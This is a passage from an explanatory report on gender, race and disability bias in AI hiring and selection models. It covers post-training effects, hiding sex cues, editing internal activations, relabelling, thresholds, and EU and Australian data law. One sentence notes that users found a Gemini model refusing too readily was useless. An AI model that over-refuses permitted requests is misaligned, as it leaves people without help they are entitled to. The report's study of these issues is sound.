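Corrections have also overshot in hiring, though less visibly. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* found that, across 177 occupations, post-trained models chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men. In earlier experiments with fictitious applications, human employers favoured women by about 4%. But the models chose disabled applicants 6% less often than others. In the safety training data of Olmo 3, an open model, examples arguing for disabled people's equality were 34% rarer than similar examples about gender. This suggests that post-training mainly helps the groups its examples discuss, though the evidence on training data comes from one family of models.

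The small gaps before post-training are only weakly reassuring, because those models also hardly responded to applicants' qualifications. In ten matched pairs of models, post-training multiplied the advantage for women by about five and the weights on qualifications by 3.4 to 4.5. The weight on being a woman therefore rose by only about 10% to 50% relative to qualifications. Much of the gap's growth comes from the models responding more strongly to differences between applicants in general.

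### Hiding sex from the model, or editing it out

A party that can't retrain a model can at least hide the candidates' sex from it. Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, had 20 language models choose between a woman and a man in situations such as promotions, mortgages and elections. Each pair of documents appeared twice, with the sexes swapped the second time. The models chose the woman 56.4% of the time. That fell to 54.1% when Rozado removed the line stating each person's sex but left the names. When being chosen was bad for the person, as with a layoff or an eviction, the models chose the woman 48.7% of the time.

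Rozado recommends hiding such cues while still monitoring results for each group. Removing names as well would probably help more, but a biography can reveal a candidate's sex in many other ways.

Editing a model's internal numbers is meant to work whichever clue reveals the person's sex. Karvonen and Marks did this in their hiring tests at every layer of a model (one of the successive stages of its calculation). If x is the list of numbers at some point, u is the direction for sex or race and b is the midpoint between the two groups, the edit is

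x′ = x − (x · u − b)u

Every applicant then has the same position, b, along that direction. The 2016 method for word vectors used zero instead of a midpoint. When Karvonen and Marks tried zero, Google's Gemma 3 models could no longer give valid answers, probably because zero was far from any value the models normally produce.

The edit shrank the hiring gaps that had remained despite four written instructions against bias. It also worked on résumés that had no names but mentioned an alumni group at a historically Black or mostly White college. Since the directions came from examples that used names or explicit descriptions, the models seem to represent a name and a college affiliation in partly the same way.

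This success is compatible with Gonen and Goldberg's result, because they tested whether a new classifier could still find gender in the vectors, while Karvonen and Marks tested whether the model's decisions still depended on it. Any information about gender that remains in an edited model could still affect its decisions on a different task.

*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* gives a reason to keep checking models after their answers pass a test. It describes a direction in several models that represents expertise, and shifting the models' internal activations along it changed which candidates they chose in hiring tasks. The models' internal representations often differed more between groups than their answers did, so a new prompt may bring out a distinction that the test missed.

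Editing also requires access to the model's internal numbers, which users of Claude, GPT or Gemini don't have. Somebody has to choose which traits to edit, and Karvonen and Marks covered only two sexes and two races. Some tasks need the information that editing removes, so an edited model might translate a woman's words into Italian with masculine endings, or misjudge her chances in a district where voters are prejudiced.

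### Changing the label or the threshold

When the label causes the problem, choosing a better label fixes it more directly than any of these methods. A well-known American health care algorithm used patients' past spending to estimate how much care they needed. Because less money had been spent on Black patients' care, the algorithm underestimated their needs. Predicting illness instead of spending addresses the cause of that error.

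The Australian Human Rights Commission recommends looking for a fairer target but notes that a developer may have no data on one. For the legislator model, possible targets include laws passed, laws passed inside other bills, and performance against a benchmark for members in similar positions. Choosing between them means deciding what a good legislator does, and a party should decide that before it sees which newcomers each target favours.

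A developer can also leave the label unchanged and lower the score that members of a disadvantaged group need to be selected. In another of the Commission's simulations, lower average incomes led the electricity company's model to select Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people 25% less often than others. A lower threshold reduced this gap to 2%. But the Indigenous customers it selected, who had been profitable 8% less often than the others, were now profitable 23% less often. The Commission expects the company would have to cancel some customers' debts and bear the cost.

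That simulation assumed that the difference in profitability was real. If a group's labels were instead too low, a lower threshold for that group could improve the selection by admitting people who had been wrongly marked down.

### Declining to predict

The Commission also advises organisations with poor data to reconsider using AI at all. The case for reconsidering is strong when a party wants to predict which newcomer would do the job well, because the estimates are based mainly on experienced members and vary with the decade and the majority party. The model could still summarise each candidate's experience without scoring it.

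Refusing also has drawbacks. It returns the decision to party officials, whose prejudices may be worse than a model's and are much harder to test. Simons and Frankel argue that there may be no neutral option in such cases, since leaving an unequal process alone also has effects. Gemini's users also found that a model that refuses too readily is useless.

Sometimes a system can avoid guessing without refusing to answer. Wang and colleagues give the example of the Turkish sentence "o bir doktor", whose pronoun doesn't indicate sex. Google Translate offers both "she is a doctor" and "he is a doctor", and the user, who may know the doctor, chooses. A forecasting model could similarly show a party a newcomer's chances both with and without the party's full support.

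### What the law asks of training data

American law can prevent a correction. In Simons and Frankel's example, the social network's developers find that the best way to narrow the gap in job advertisements is to give the model each user's sex, but their lawyers tell them that discrimination law forbids it. Australian law is more permissive. The Australian Human Rights Commission notes that the Sex Discrimination Act allows special measures intended to achieve substantive equality between women and men.

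Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act regulates the data used to develop "high-risk" systems, a category that includes software for recruiting and selecting workers. Developers must document where their data came from and what they assume the data measure. They must examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs, as in the election example. They must take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose.

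A developer who trained a hiring model only on records from 1985 would struggle to call them representative of today's applicants. But Article 10 of the EU AI Act doesn't settle whether a model should match present facts or offset past exclusion. Developers also need an outside measure of the truth to check labels for errors.

It is also unclear whether Article 10 would cover a party's candidate-selection tool. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes job recruitment and systems meant to influence elections or how people vote, but ranking would-be candidates does not clearly fit either category. General-purpose language models fall under separate rules, which require their developers to publish a summary of the training content.

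Checking for bias often requires data about people's race, health or beliefs, which European privacy law restricts. The AI Act already let developers of high-risk systems process such data to detect bias. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus adds an Article 4a that extends this permission to other groups, including organisations that use those systems. The change matters less for comparing women with men, because sex isn't on the list of specially protected data. A table of candidates that includes their party would need more care than one that includes their sex, since political opinions are on the list.

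The Omnibus also postponed the duties. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the start date for rules on high-risk uses such as hiring has moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028 as the start date for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. During the delay, an employer in the EU that uses a hiring model must still obey existing laws against sex discrimination.
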